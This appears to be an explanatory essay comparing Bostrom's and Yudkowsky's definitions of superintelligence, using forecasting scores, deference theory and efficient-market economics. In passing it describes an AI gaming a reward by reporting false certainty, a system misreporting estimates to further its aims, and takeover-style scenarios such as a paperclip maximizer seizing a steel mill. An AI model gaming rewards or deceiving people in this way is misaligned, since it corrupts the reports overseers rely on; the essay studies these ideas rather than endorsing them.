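# Superintelligence defined by errors and better strategies that humans cannot find

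## What the two definitions say and the terms they need

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" humans in cognitive performance across "virtually all domains of interest". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of artificial intelligence, proposed a different definition, in which people cannot predict which way the system's estimates will be wrong and cannot think of a strategy that would serve its aims better than the one it chose.

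Bostrom was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2024 and directed the Future of Humanity Institute there from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. His definition comes from the second chapter of a book. Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, including the original opening, where Bostrom offers it only "tentatively". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Penguin, the book's publisher, credits him with founding the field of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also co-wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI in a 2014 Cambridge handbook.

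Yudkowsky took the term *efficient* from economics, where a market is efficient if nobody can reliably outguess its prices. A system is efficient relative to a group of people if it makes no error, in its estimates or its choice of strategy, that the group can foresee. According to *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, a system that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is "almost surely superintelligent". Bostrom's definition is a *margin definition* because it depends on how far the system's performance exceeds that of humans.

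### Error and foreseeable error

Suppose Ines and Tom each guess every morning how many passengers will take a ferry that day. Ines is always off by exactly 10, and each day she is equally likely to be too high or too low. Tom always guesses 3 too low. On a day with 200 passengers, Ines guesses 190 or 210, and Tom guesses 197.

Tom is more accurate than Ines. Statisticians often square each miss before averaging, so that large misses count for more, and on that measure Ines averages 100 and Tom 9. But anyone who has seen Tom's record can add 3 to tomorrow's guess and get it exactly right, while no fixed correction improves Ines's guesses. Adding c passengers to all of them changes her average squared miss to 100 + c², which is worse for any c other than zero. For example, adding 10 makes her right half the time and off by 20 the other half.

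People know that Ines will be wrong tomorrow and by how much, but they cannot improve her guess because they don't know the direction of her error. A *foreseeable error* is an error whose direction someone could have stated before learning the outcome. Tom's errors are foreseeable and Ines's are not, although hers are more than three times as large.

To foresee Ines's error, someone must predict its direction before the crew counts the tickets in the evening. After the count, everybody can see that she guessed high, but that is hindsight. The prediction must also come from a repeatable method, because someone who calls the direction of her error on a single morning has an even chance of being right by luck. Whether her errors are foreseeable also depends on who is predicting them. If a deckhand notices that Ines guesses high on wet days and low on dry ones, the deckhand can foresee her errors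 even though the passengers still have only an even chance of guessing their direction.

Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to far more capable systems. According to Arbital, one shouldn't assume that a superintelligence knows the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But someone who expects its estimate to be 10 percent too high is claiming to have found a flaw that the superintelligence missed, even though it should have been able to find that flaw by the same reasoning.

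### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts are probabilities, and it is harder to say when a probability is wrong. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 percent chance has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry. Meteorologists had already argued for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). He attributed the chief difficulty to the lack of an agreed scale for how good a forecast is.

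The measure that now carries his name, the *Brier score*, is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The same forecast for an event that fails to happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes that figure a useful reference point. (Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, and so gives twice these numbers.)

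The squaring gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who thinks that rain has an 80 percent chance, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty instead would bring an expected score of 0.20, which is worse. Simpler rules can fail on this point. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what happens if a developer trains an AI by rewarding it in proportion to the probability it gave to the true answer. The AI learns to put 100 percent on whatever it thinks likeliest. With a belief of 80 percent, an honest forecast would earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, and false certainty earns 0.8. (Yudkowsky and Soares themselves favour a score based on the logarithm of the probability, partly because it comes out the same whether one treats the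 colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two.)

Probabilities can contain foreseeable errors, just as Tom's guesses do. If a forecaster announces a 0.8 chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on 90 of them, the average Brier score is 0.10. A listener who already knew to read this forecaster's 0.8 as 0.9 would have scored 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is like Tom's three missing passengers, an error that somebody else could have removed. The other 0.09 is like Ines's coin, because nobody can reduce it without knowing something about which days will be dry.

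A margin definition compares a system's whole score with the scores that people achieve. Epistemic efficiency, the half of Yudkowsky's idea that covers estimates, concerns only the part of the system's score that people could have removed.

### Judging a strategy

Choices need another measure, because a good choice can end badly. A courier can take a hill road and deliver 60 parcels for certain, or take a coast road that is open on half of all days. She delivers 140 parcels if the coast road is open and none if it is shut. The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For the coast road that is 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 0 = 70 parcels, against 60 for the hill road. If she wants to deliver as many parcels as possible over the year, she should take the coast road. If she finds it shut one morning, she has had bad luck but has not made a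 foreseeable error.

Now suppose that her firm pays a flat daily wage for 50 parcels or more and nothing for fewer, and that she cares only about the wage. If a paid day counts as 1 and an unpaid day as 0, the hill road is worth 1 and the coast road 0.5. Taking the coast road is now a mistake, and anyone who knew how she was paid could have told her so before she set out. The roads and the odds are the same as before, but she has a different *utility function*, the numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent is trying to achieve.

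Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an ideal agent built on these two ideas. The agent assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, uses those numbers to calculate the expected value of each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected value. No real machine could do this. Even a monitor with a million pixels, each on or off, has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, and Bostrom points out that this is more than all the computations anyone expects the observable universe ever to contain. Efficiency relative to humans is a much weaker requirement. The system's strategy must be at least as good, by its own utility function, as the best one people can think of, but there may be a better one that neither people nor the system have found.

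A machine need not store a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved, roughly, that anything which pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities by its own standards or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that anyone can check the probabilities against what happens, but the utility function is a free choice. If Alice hates pineapple on pizza and Bob likes it, getting a pineapple pizza is a failure for her and a success for him, and an onlooker who does not know their tastes cannot tell which of them ordered well.

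### In what, and compared with whom

Both definitions rely on the word *domain*, meaning a class of problems within which one compares performance, such as chess or weather forecasting. Bostrom requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest, which rules out a chess engine, however strong. Yudkowsky's term can also apply to a single domain, so a chess engine can be efficient relative to an ordinary player at chess and at nothing else.

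Where a domain ends is partly a matter of choice, and the choice can change how strong a system looks. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of noughts and crosses. On paper, the game has a best way to play that many people know, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw with them. In a room with a real opponent, it might win by sabotaging the other player, because the domain now includes everything that can happen in the room. Bostrom reports that a crossword program called Dr. Fill entered an American tournament in 2012 and finished in the top quarter of the field. It perfectly completed the puzzle that people found hardest, but failed on a couple that required spelling backwards or writing answers diagonally. Dr. Fill therefore looks much stronger if the domain is ordinary crosswords than if it is all crosswords. A person who knew how the program worked might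 also have guessed which puzzles would give it trouble.

The *comparison group* is the people against whom one judges a system, together with their time, tools and organisation. Whether a system counts as efficient depends on the group chosen. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. He is efficient relative to most players, who should doubt their own analysis if one of his moves looks bad to them, but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program that can find his mistakes. The page adds that being somewhat better is not enough, because a moderately stronger opponent will usually beat you but will still sometimes make a blunder that you correctly recognise.

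Bostrom's sentence doesn't specify which humans he means. When he and Vincent Müller surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, they asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as "a typical human", and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. For superintelligence, the survey used a stricter comparison, "every human in most professions". In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems that beat large groups of experts at virtually everything. They picture tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years, using only the technology of 2010. Without such a limit, they note, people could in theory match any machine by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

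Three questions remain about the two definitions. The first is which is sharper, meaning that two careful people applying it to the same machine would reach the same answer. The second is which is easier to test, since testing for a margin requires a measure of performance and testing for foreseeable errors requires someone to foresee them. The third is whether a system could meet one definition and fail the other. Such a system might be like Tom, who is well ahead of everyone but still reliably 3 too low, or like Ines, whose errors nobody can predict but who has no great lead over anyone.

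## The case for defining superintelligence by errors humans cannot foresee

The argument for Yudkowsky's definition is that a capable enough system would already have made any correction that people could suggest. In Arbital's example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, the system can also follow any reasoning that leads people to expect an overestimate, and lower its estimate.

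Yudkowsky and others developed the idea on Arbital in about 2016 and 2017. The entry on efficiency is undated, but its companion, *Superintelligent*, was last revised on 9 June 2016, and another entry that uses the term refers to the state of computer Go in 2017.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares restated the idea as "relative efficiency" in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice is efficient relative to Bob in a domain if Bob cannot predict any of the ways her predictions are wrong or her actions fall short of her goals. Their example is now a visit from aliens with millennia more science than ours. Nobody should expect the aliens' estimate to be 10 percent too low because they forgot how light hydrogen is.

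Taken literally, the new wording is stricter than Arbital's. Bob can predict that Magnus Carlsen will fall short by losing to Stockfish, even if Bob can't suggest a better move. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently don't intend the literal reading, since they count Carlsen as efficient relative to ordinary players. Arbital's version is clearer because it requires Bob to have a better strategy.

### The condition on estimates

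Let X be the true value of some quantity, A the system's estimate of it, and H everything that people know. The system is epistemically efficient if, for every quantity in the domain,

E[X − A | H] = 0.

The left side is the average error people should expect, given what they know. If they have good reason to think the estimate is 10 percent too high, the average is negative and the system fails.

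The condition concerns the average error, so strictly, people foresee an error only if they can say which way it goes on average. The average can be zero even when one direction is much more likely than the other. Suppose a house has a 1 percent chance each year of a flood that would cost £50,000, and a system estimates next year's damage at £500. Anyone who predicts that this is too high will be right in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year the estimate is £49,500 too low, so the errors cancel out. Lowering the estimate would increase the average squared error. Arbital gives a similar example of a trader who earns a steady income by selling options until one of them wipes out the gains.

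It also matters whether H includes A, meaning whether people judge the estimate before or after they see it. Before they see it, the condition requires only that their own best estimate of X match their best guess of what the system's estimate will be. A very bad forecaster can meet this condition. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes an "anti-expert", which could be a weather forecaster who gives rain a 20 percent chance on every wet day and an 80 percent chance on every dry day. If half of all days are wet, the forecast is 80 points too low half the time and 80 points too high the other half, so the average error is zero. But anyone who knows the pattern and hears the forecast can tell for certain whether it will rain.

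If H includes A, the condition becomes E[X | H, A] = A. People who have seen the estimate and take into account everything else they know can do no better than repeat it. The anti-expert fails this test badly. The stricter version implies the looser one, because if the error averages zero for each possible estimate, it averages zero overall. Arbital's wording fits either version, but the stricter one matches the chess comparison, in which a player sees Carlsen's move and then doubts their own analysis.

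### The condition on strategies

Call the system's plan of action π₀ and its utility function U. The system is instrumentally efficient if people cannot think of any plan π₁, among the options open to it, for which

E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀].

Arbital uses this condition to rule out predictions about what an AI would do. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Someone predicts that the system will follow π₀, but people can see a plan π₁ that would apparently serve its aims better.
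2. They should therefore expect it not to follow π₀. They need not expect it to follow π₁, because there may be a third plan that beats both.
3. If it follows π₀ anyway, they should conclude that π₁ had a flaw they missed or that π₀ was better than it looked.

The standard example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Someone might predict that it will buy up wire from hardware shops, but a listener who realises that taking over a steel mill would produce far more paperclips should reject that prediction. This reasoning requires only that the AI notice what a person would notice after five minutes of thought, not that it be efficient relative to all of humanity.

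Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a supposedly brilliant AI tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. In December 2024 they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether Ultron had more effective methods, and it listed many.

The rule gives a strong presumption, short of certainty. According to Yudkowsky, a better plan refutes the prediction "by default" and makes it very likely that the system won't follow π₀. How far people should trust the system over themselves depends on how reliable it is. Suppose a person is 90 percent sure that π₁ is better, and the system then chooses π₀. If the system picks the better of two plans 99 percent of the time, the chance that π₀ was better after all is

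(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92.

If the system is right only 80 percent of the time, the same calculation gives a 0.31 probability that it is right here, and the person should still think that it made a mistake. The person should side with the system only if its reliability exceeds their own confidence. This is why a slightly better chess player is not efficient relative to a slightly worse one.

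People cannot use the rule to predict which plan the system will choose. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a weaker player cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win. When Stockfish makes a surprising move, the weaker player learns something about the position, just as people learn in step 3 that π₀ is better than it looked.

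A choice may also surprise people because they are wrong about U, just as an onlooker may misjudge a pizza order without knowing the customer's tastes. The paperclip example excludes this explanation by stipulating the AI's goal.

A system can also fail the condition on estimates and still meet the condition on strategies, because better information does not always change the best action. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) tested this with an image classifier and five radiologists, using 500 chest X-rays and five medical conditions. On average, adding a radiologist's reading improved the predictions. The paper then estimated how often the reading could improve the decision in the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most. When correct positives and correct negatives counted equally, acting was worthwhile at any probability above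 50 percent, and the reading had no value for the decision in 11 percent of these cases. When a correct negative counted five times as much, acting was worthwhile only above 83 percent, and the reading had no value in 97 percent of them. The radiologists could still see errors in the classifier's probabilities, but under this second weighting, correcting them rarely changed the decision.

### How strong the claim is

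Strictly, Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* defines superintelligence by margin rather than by efficiency. A superintelligence must be better than all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, or at least perform optimally where no such margin is possible. Yudkowsky adds that this "should almost always imply" epistemic efficiency relative to every human and every human group, and that one should suppose instrumental efficiency as well. In the other direction, Arbital says an efficient agent is "almost surely" superintelligent, which makes efficiency very strong evidence of superintelligence, though not proof.

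Some people had called corporations superintelligences, but Arbital's entry on efficiency rejects this because corporations are not efficient. For example, a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that keeping that person was a mistake. The argument works only if every superintelligence is efficient, so Arbital drops the "almost" here.

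A reply in the comments below the entry argues that efficiency is plausible to expect from enough raw cognitive power, and that it has precedents in market prices and game-playing programs. The reply adds that the concept offers a short answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will pursue its goal in a way that a person can already improve on. But it concedes that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do. Critics go further, objecting that efficiency is rarely necessary for the outcomes that matter.

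Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* places efficiency on a scale of ability relative to people, with examples mostly from chess.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its operators cannot | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Weaker than its operators but sometimes surprising | Chess in 1986, against a master |
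| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Better by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways that shock experts | First signs in Go in 2017 |
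| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Draughts in 2007 |

On this scale, a program that always wins may still fall short of efficiency, because people might see mistakes in games that it won. An efficient program may fall short of being strongly superhuman, the level that resembles Bostrom's "greatly exceeds". But a program can also reach a higher level without meeting a lower one. An optimal program for noughts and crosses is efficient but not superhuman, because people can match it. A program might also shock human masters with the strength of its play while still making some moves that they can see are wrong. On Arbital's account, then, a system can be far ahead of people in a single domain without being efficient there. The claim that superintelligence almost always implies efficiency depends on such visible mistakes disappearing once a system is far ahead in every domain.

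Arbital is also inconsistent about chess. Its scale puts chess programs at roughly the efficient level in 2016, with a note asking for a citation. But according to its entry on efficiency, modern programs were not yet so strong that every apparent mistake must actually be a good move.

### A short proof and its weak point

A reader's comment on Arbital offers a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about. It also assumes that a superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. If people could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could predict it too. It would then be knowingly biased, which contradicts the first assumption.

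That assumption is reasonable for what a system believes but not for what it reports. A system that could further its aims by misleading people might report a number it knew to be too high, and people who knew those aims could foresee the direction of the error. The proof therefore applies only if A is the system's real estimate.

The weak point of the proof is its assumption about the system predicting its own errors. Suppose that a system is prone to a hundred errors, of which it can find 99 and people can find ten. It is far better than people at finding them, but if the one it misses is among their ten, they can foresee an error that it cannot. For the proof to work, the system must find every error that people can find. Given that it corrects every error it finds, this amounts to assuming that people can foresee none of its errors, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

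The proof would work if each kind of error counted as a separate domain and a superintelligence had to be better in every domain, however small. But it would work only because the definition of superintelligence would then include efficiency. Bostrom's definition does not support this change, because it requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains of interest.

A sounder argument relies on what the system knows. Call this S, and suppose that it includes everything in H. Suppose also that the system starts from the same *prior* as people, meaning the same probabilities before any evidence comes in, and that it calculates A = E[X | S] exactly. Given S, its expected error is zero. People know less than S, so the error they expect is an average over several possible versions of S, and in each version the expected error is zero:

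E[X − A | H] = E[ E[X − A | S] | H ] = 0.

The result still holds after people see A, because the system already has that estimate. No real system can calculate such averages exactly for hard questions, so in practice the argument shows only that foreseeable errors should become rarer as a system gets closer to this ideal.

The argument also fails if people know something that the system does not. Someone who has just hidden a coin in their left hand can foresee the error in a system's estimate of a 50 percent chance that it is there, however intelligent the system is. When Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence with the price of Microsoft shares, he specifies that the person trying to predict the price has no private information. Arbital's argument has the same limit, because it concerns reasoning that the system could reproduce, and the system could not work out where the coin is by reasoning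 alone.

### What research on deference adds

*Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) proves that when two ideal reasoners share a prior but have different private information, neither can publicly announce the direction in which they expect the other's future estimate to differ from their own. The theorem concerns the same gap as the error people expect from a system before they see its estimate A. That error is E[X | H] − E[A | H], their own estimate minus the one they expect from the system.

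The proof considers every situation consistent with the two reasoners' common knowledge. Across these situations, the first reasoner's estimate, the second reasoner's estimate, and the first reasoner's guess about the second's estimate all have the same average as the true value. The gap that the first reasoner expects between the two estimates must therefore average zero. If both know that this gap is never negative, it cannot be positive in any situation, because there would be no negative gap to offset it.

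The person who hid the coin can expect the guesser's estimate to be wrong. But if they announce that the guesser will put too low a probability on the left hand, the guesser learns where the coin is and raises the estimate, which makes the announcement false. So someone with private knowledge can use it to foresee another person's errors only until they share it.

Hanson's theorem can hold between two equally intelligent reasoners. It also assumes that they share a prior and calculate perfectly, which real people rarely do. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) considered reasoners with limited computing power. If they agree that their estimates pass certain simple consistency checks, they can knowingly keep disagreeing about a question only if they also disagree about the size of someone's average error. So a person who openly maintains that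 a system will be wrong in a particular direction is also claiming that it has a general bias.

Dorst and colleagues ask when someone should defer to an expert. They say a person defers if, for any decision, they would rather use the expert's probabilities than their own, while still judging results by their own utility function. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called *Total Trust*. It requires that, for any quantity and any threshold, a person who learns that the expert's estimate is at least the threshold must then have an estimate at least that high too.

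Both are also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every measure of accuracy that, like the Brier score, rewards honest reporting. The theorem assumes a finite number of possibilities, and the part about decisions covers all questions at once. For a single question, such as tomorrow's weather, the paper shows that willingness to let the expert decide implies trust, but only conjectures the converse. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends the result about accuracy to measures that score all of an expert's estimates together.

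Another of their examples, adapted here to rain, shows that being more accurate on a single measure is not enough. Someone who gives rain a 40 percent chance every day consults an adviser. On half of all days the adviser gives rain a 90 percent chance, and it rains on 80 percent of them. On the other half the adviser gives it 40 percent, and it never rains. The adviser's average Brier score is 0.165, which is better than the person's 0.24. Suppose a ticket costs £85 and pays £100 if it rains. The person would never buy one, but the adviser would buy one whenever the forecast was 90 percent and lose £5 each time on average. The person should therefore not let the adviser decide about the ticket, even though the adviser has the better score.

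Trust is in turn weaker than efficiency. *Local Trust*, a post explaining the paper's ideas, describes a forecaster called Alice who uses only four probabilities.

| Alice's chance of rain | Share of days | How often it rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | Always |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | Never |

Suppose that a ticket paying £100 if it rains costs £72. It rains on 40 percent of days overall, so someone who had to decide without hearing Alice's forecast would not buy it. Alice would buy it whenever she gave rain 75 or 100 percent. She would gain £1.20 a day on average, because her gains on the days she gives 100 percent exceed her losses on the days she gives 75. Letting Alice decide is therefore better than deciding without her forecast, and the post explains that the same is true for any bet on rain. But a listener who heard her forecast and knew from her record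 that her 75 percent means 70 would buy only when she gave 100 percent, and would gain about £1.87 a day. Because the listener can foresee this error, Alice is not efficient relative to the listener, even though the listener would do better to let her decide than to decide without her forecast.

This gap closes if people trust the expert on every question at once and the expert is certain what its own opinions are. Dorst and colleagues note that trust then requires people to adopt the expert's estimates exactly, which is the strict condition E[X | H, A] = A. An expert that is unsure what its own opinions are cannot meet that condition on every question, because people who have heard all of its estimates know more about what those estimates are than the expert does.

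*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) applies the theorem to the question of when to delegate decisions to an AI and finds that total trust is rare in practice. The result also assumes that the AI shares the person's aims. An instrumentally efficient system pursues its own aims, so people's inability to improve on its strategy gives them no reason to want it carried out.

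According to *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely than human ones to be true, and that humanity should therefore defer to it whenever feasible. His argument relies on greater accuracy, but Alice shows that greater accuracy is not enough to justify adopting a forecaster's estimates unchanged, whereas epistemic efficiency would be.

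Others have proposed weaker principles. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, argue that people should heed a superintelligence whenever possible but keep exercising their own reason as much as they can, to preserve their practical wisdom. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends treating an AI's output as one part of the total evidence, partly because this keeps human experts in practice and gives them a reason to oversee the system. For a system that meets the strict condition, weighing all the evidence gives the system's own estimate, so this advice agrees with Bostrom's. The two can differ for a forecaster who does not meet the condition. When Alice gives rain a 75 percent chance, her listener would accept 75 under Bostrom's principle, but weighing all the evidence gives 70.

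## How far the comparison with efficient markets holds

Yudkowsky's main precedent for an estimate that people cannot correct is the price of a heavily traded share. Economists call a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. The economist Eugene Fama gave this definition in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), but added that it is too general to test because it does not specify what a correct price would be.

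To fill the gap, he assumed that investors require a certain return for holding each share, depending on its risk. Let r be the return that the share goes on to earn, r* the return that would just compensate investors for the risk, and Φ some set of information. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if

E[r − r* | Φ] = 0.

The formula means that nobody who uses only the information in Φ can expect to earn more than the fair return. It has the same form as the condition on a system's estimates, E[X − A | H] = 0, with Φ in place of H. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed in 1900 that a speculator's expected profit should be zero, but his work went unnoticed for sixty years.

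Efficiency in economics was always relative to a set of information, Φ. Fama sorted tests of efficiency by what Φ contains. In weak-form tests it contains only past prices, and in semi-strong tests it also includes public news such as company earnings. In strong-form tests, researchers check whether some investors have private information that prices do not yet reflect. In 1970 Fama saw no important evidence against efficiency in the first two kinds of test and only limited evidence in the third. He never expected prices to reflect all information, and used the three levels to find out where the claim fails.

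Yudkowsky's version depends on what people can work out, but Fama's formula does not. The average in the formula is the result of a perfect calculation from the information set Φ, regardless of who can perform it. If published accounts contain a pattern that no human analyst could find, and prices don't reflect it, the market fails Fama's condition even though no person can foresee the error. Fama comes closer to Yudkowsky elsewhere, when he writes that disagreement among investors does not imply inefficiency unless some of them can consistently make better evaluations of the information than those implicit in market prices. By that standard, whether a market is efficient depends on who the investors are.

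Michael Jensen's 1978 definition of market efficiency also applies to a given set of information, but it allows for costs. In *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991), Fama summarises it as saying that prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on more of it no longer exceeds the cost. If a share trades at £100, the public evidence supports £100.30, and buying and selling it costs 50p, nobody can gain by correcting the price. The market is efficient in Jensen's sense, even though the public evidence shows that the price is too low. Fama concedes that the strict version without costs is "surely false" but keeps it as a benchmark. Epistemic efficiency also makes no allowance for costs, so read literally it is stricter than Jensen's definition.

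### How errors disappear

Prices become hard to predict because people get paid for predicting them. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines someone's uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he loves *Super Mario Bros.* If nobody in finance had heard of the game, the shares might sell for a dollar. The first hedge fund to discover it would rush to buy, expecting to gain almost $14 on its first share. Its buying would push the price up until further shares offered no worthwhile gain. By then the price would reflect the game's popularity, so the uncle could no longer profit from knowing about it.

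No participant in this process has to know everything. If market prices don't reflect a fact about Super Mario, one informed person with money can correct them by trading. According to Chicago Booth, Fama's business school, the process requires competition, relatively free entry and low costs of information. When people cannot profit from correcting an error, it can last for years even if many of them know about it. Arbital explains the persistent mistakes of corporations this way.

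Trading on a successful forecasting method also makes it stop working. Timmermann and Granger (2002) argue in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* that a stable pattern in prices "will self-destruct" once many investors discover it. UC San Diego's *Getting an Edge in today's Financial Markets is Possible* reports a similar conclusion from Timmermann's later work, that traders can find an advantage but cannot keep it.

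Traders in a market can profit by correcting its errors, but a single machine has no traders inside it to correct its errors for profit. Yudkowsky instead relies on the claim that the machine can use any reasoning people can. According to Arbital, this requires that the machine can always learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as the one any person or institution uses. If the true hypothesis were sometimes one that people could consider and the machine could not, people would sometimes predict better than the machine.

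This answer is weaker than the market mechanism in one respect, because a machine that could follow a line of reasoning may not have done so. Outsiders can add what they know to a market, but a machine has to come up with the relevant thought itself, on every question, before it gives its estimate. Training partly makes up for this. Developers score a model's predictions against what happened and adjust the model, so a consistent bias lowers its score, much as a mispriced share costs the seller money. But training directly removes only errors on questions that somebody can score, which excludes questions such as how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. For those, one has to assume that good habits carry over from the questions developers could check.

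A superintelligent machine can correct a known error more easily than a market can. A trader who spots an error needs capital, pays fees and may lose money even if the reasoning was sound, so a market can retain errors that everyone knows about. A machine that notices its own bias only has to change a number. If it reports its real estimates, it should retain only the errors it has not noticed.

The two claims also differ in their evidence. Fama recalls that the data on markets came before the explanation. By the early 1960s, researchers had found that share prices move almost at random, and economists then had to work out why. The claim about superintelligence began as an explanation, and there is no record of a superintelligence's estimates to compare it with.

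### Where Yudkowsky draws the limits

Arbital's claim about markets covers only companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and price changes of 10 percent over a month. Arbital argues that people are mistaken if they think they have a reliable, repeatable method for predicting such changes from public information. Prices can still turn out to be badly wrong, and sharp corrections happen, but people cannot reliably predict those corrections on that timescale.

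Yudkowsky and Soares grant exceptions even within these limits. Some of their friends made good money by predicting how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices before other investors did. Warren Buffett invested in Bank of America when it was in trouble in 2011 and made $12 billion in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in the supplement that people cannot beat the market "in most stocks most of the time". This claim is about how often people succeed, and it is much weaker than the corresponding claim about a superintelligence, which is that people should never expect to find a directional error in its estimates.

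The one-month limit also matters. Fama's 1991 review reports that the predictable part of returns is a small share of their variation over days, weeks and months, but as much as 40 percent over two to ten years in some estimates. He warns that some of the long-run evidence is fragile. For example, one study found that returns over three to five years tend to reverse, but the strong pattern disappears when the years 1926 to 1940 are excluded.

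Even so, short-run tests can miss large errors. Fama credits Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers with the argument that prices might drift far from what shares are worth and return only slowly. If a share is priced 20 percent above its value and the gap shrinks by a fiftieth each month, the expected fall over the next month is about 0.4 percent of the share's value, which is easy to miss among ordinary monthly movements of several percent. After three years, about half the gap would be gone. An investor could correctly judge that the share is overpriced and still not know whether it will fall next month.

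A share price can be a good estimate of next month's price but a poor estimate of what the company is worth. The strongest evidence for market efficiency concerns how well prices estimate future prices. Arbital's hydrogen example is more like estimating a company's worth, because it is about how close an estimate comes to a true value that people may never observe. The comparison with share prices therefore supports the example less than the shared word "efficient" suggests.

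### Who decides what the right price is

Buffett's profit may not show that he foresaw an error in the share price. Few investors wanted to hold shares in a troubled bank, and those who did may have required a high return for the risk. In that case the low price was justified, and Buffett earned a fair reward for taking a risk that did not materialise.

Market efficiency can only be tested together with a model of what return investors should require. Fama raised this *joint test problem* in 1970, and in 1991 he wrote that market efficiency "per se is not testable". If one group of shares earns 12 percent a year and the market as a whole earns 8, then either the group was too cheap, or it carries a risk for which investors require an extra 4 points. One cannot tell which from the returns alone. Fama thought that for this reason economists would probably never be able to measure precisely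 how efficient markets are.

The problem is smaller when a test covers a short period. *Event studies* measure how quickly prices respond to an announcement, such as a takeover bid. At 8 percent a year, the fair return for one trading day is about 0.03 percent. If a price jumps 5 percent on the news, it hardly matters whether the right annual figure is 8 or 12 percent. Fama considers these studies the most direct evidence on efficiency, and most of them support it.

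A machine that estimates tomorrow's ferry passengers is easier to judge than a market, because its estimate includes no reward for risk and can be checked against ticket counts. But testers still have to assume they know which quantity the machine is estimating. For the house at risk of flooding, the average yearly loss is £500, but the median is zero because most years have no flood. Reporting zero is therefore a foreseeable error if the system was asked for the average, but not if it was asked for the median. This kind of assumption is harder to make about strategies, because testers have to know the system's goal.

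### Errors that are not worth finding

Jensen allowed for the cost of acting on information. Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that the cost of gathering it causes a deeper problem. If prices already reflected everything investors could learn from research, nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did any, prices would not reflect its results, and the first person to pay for some could make a profit, so neither situation can last.

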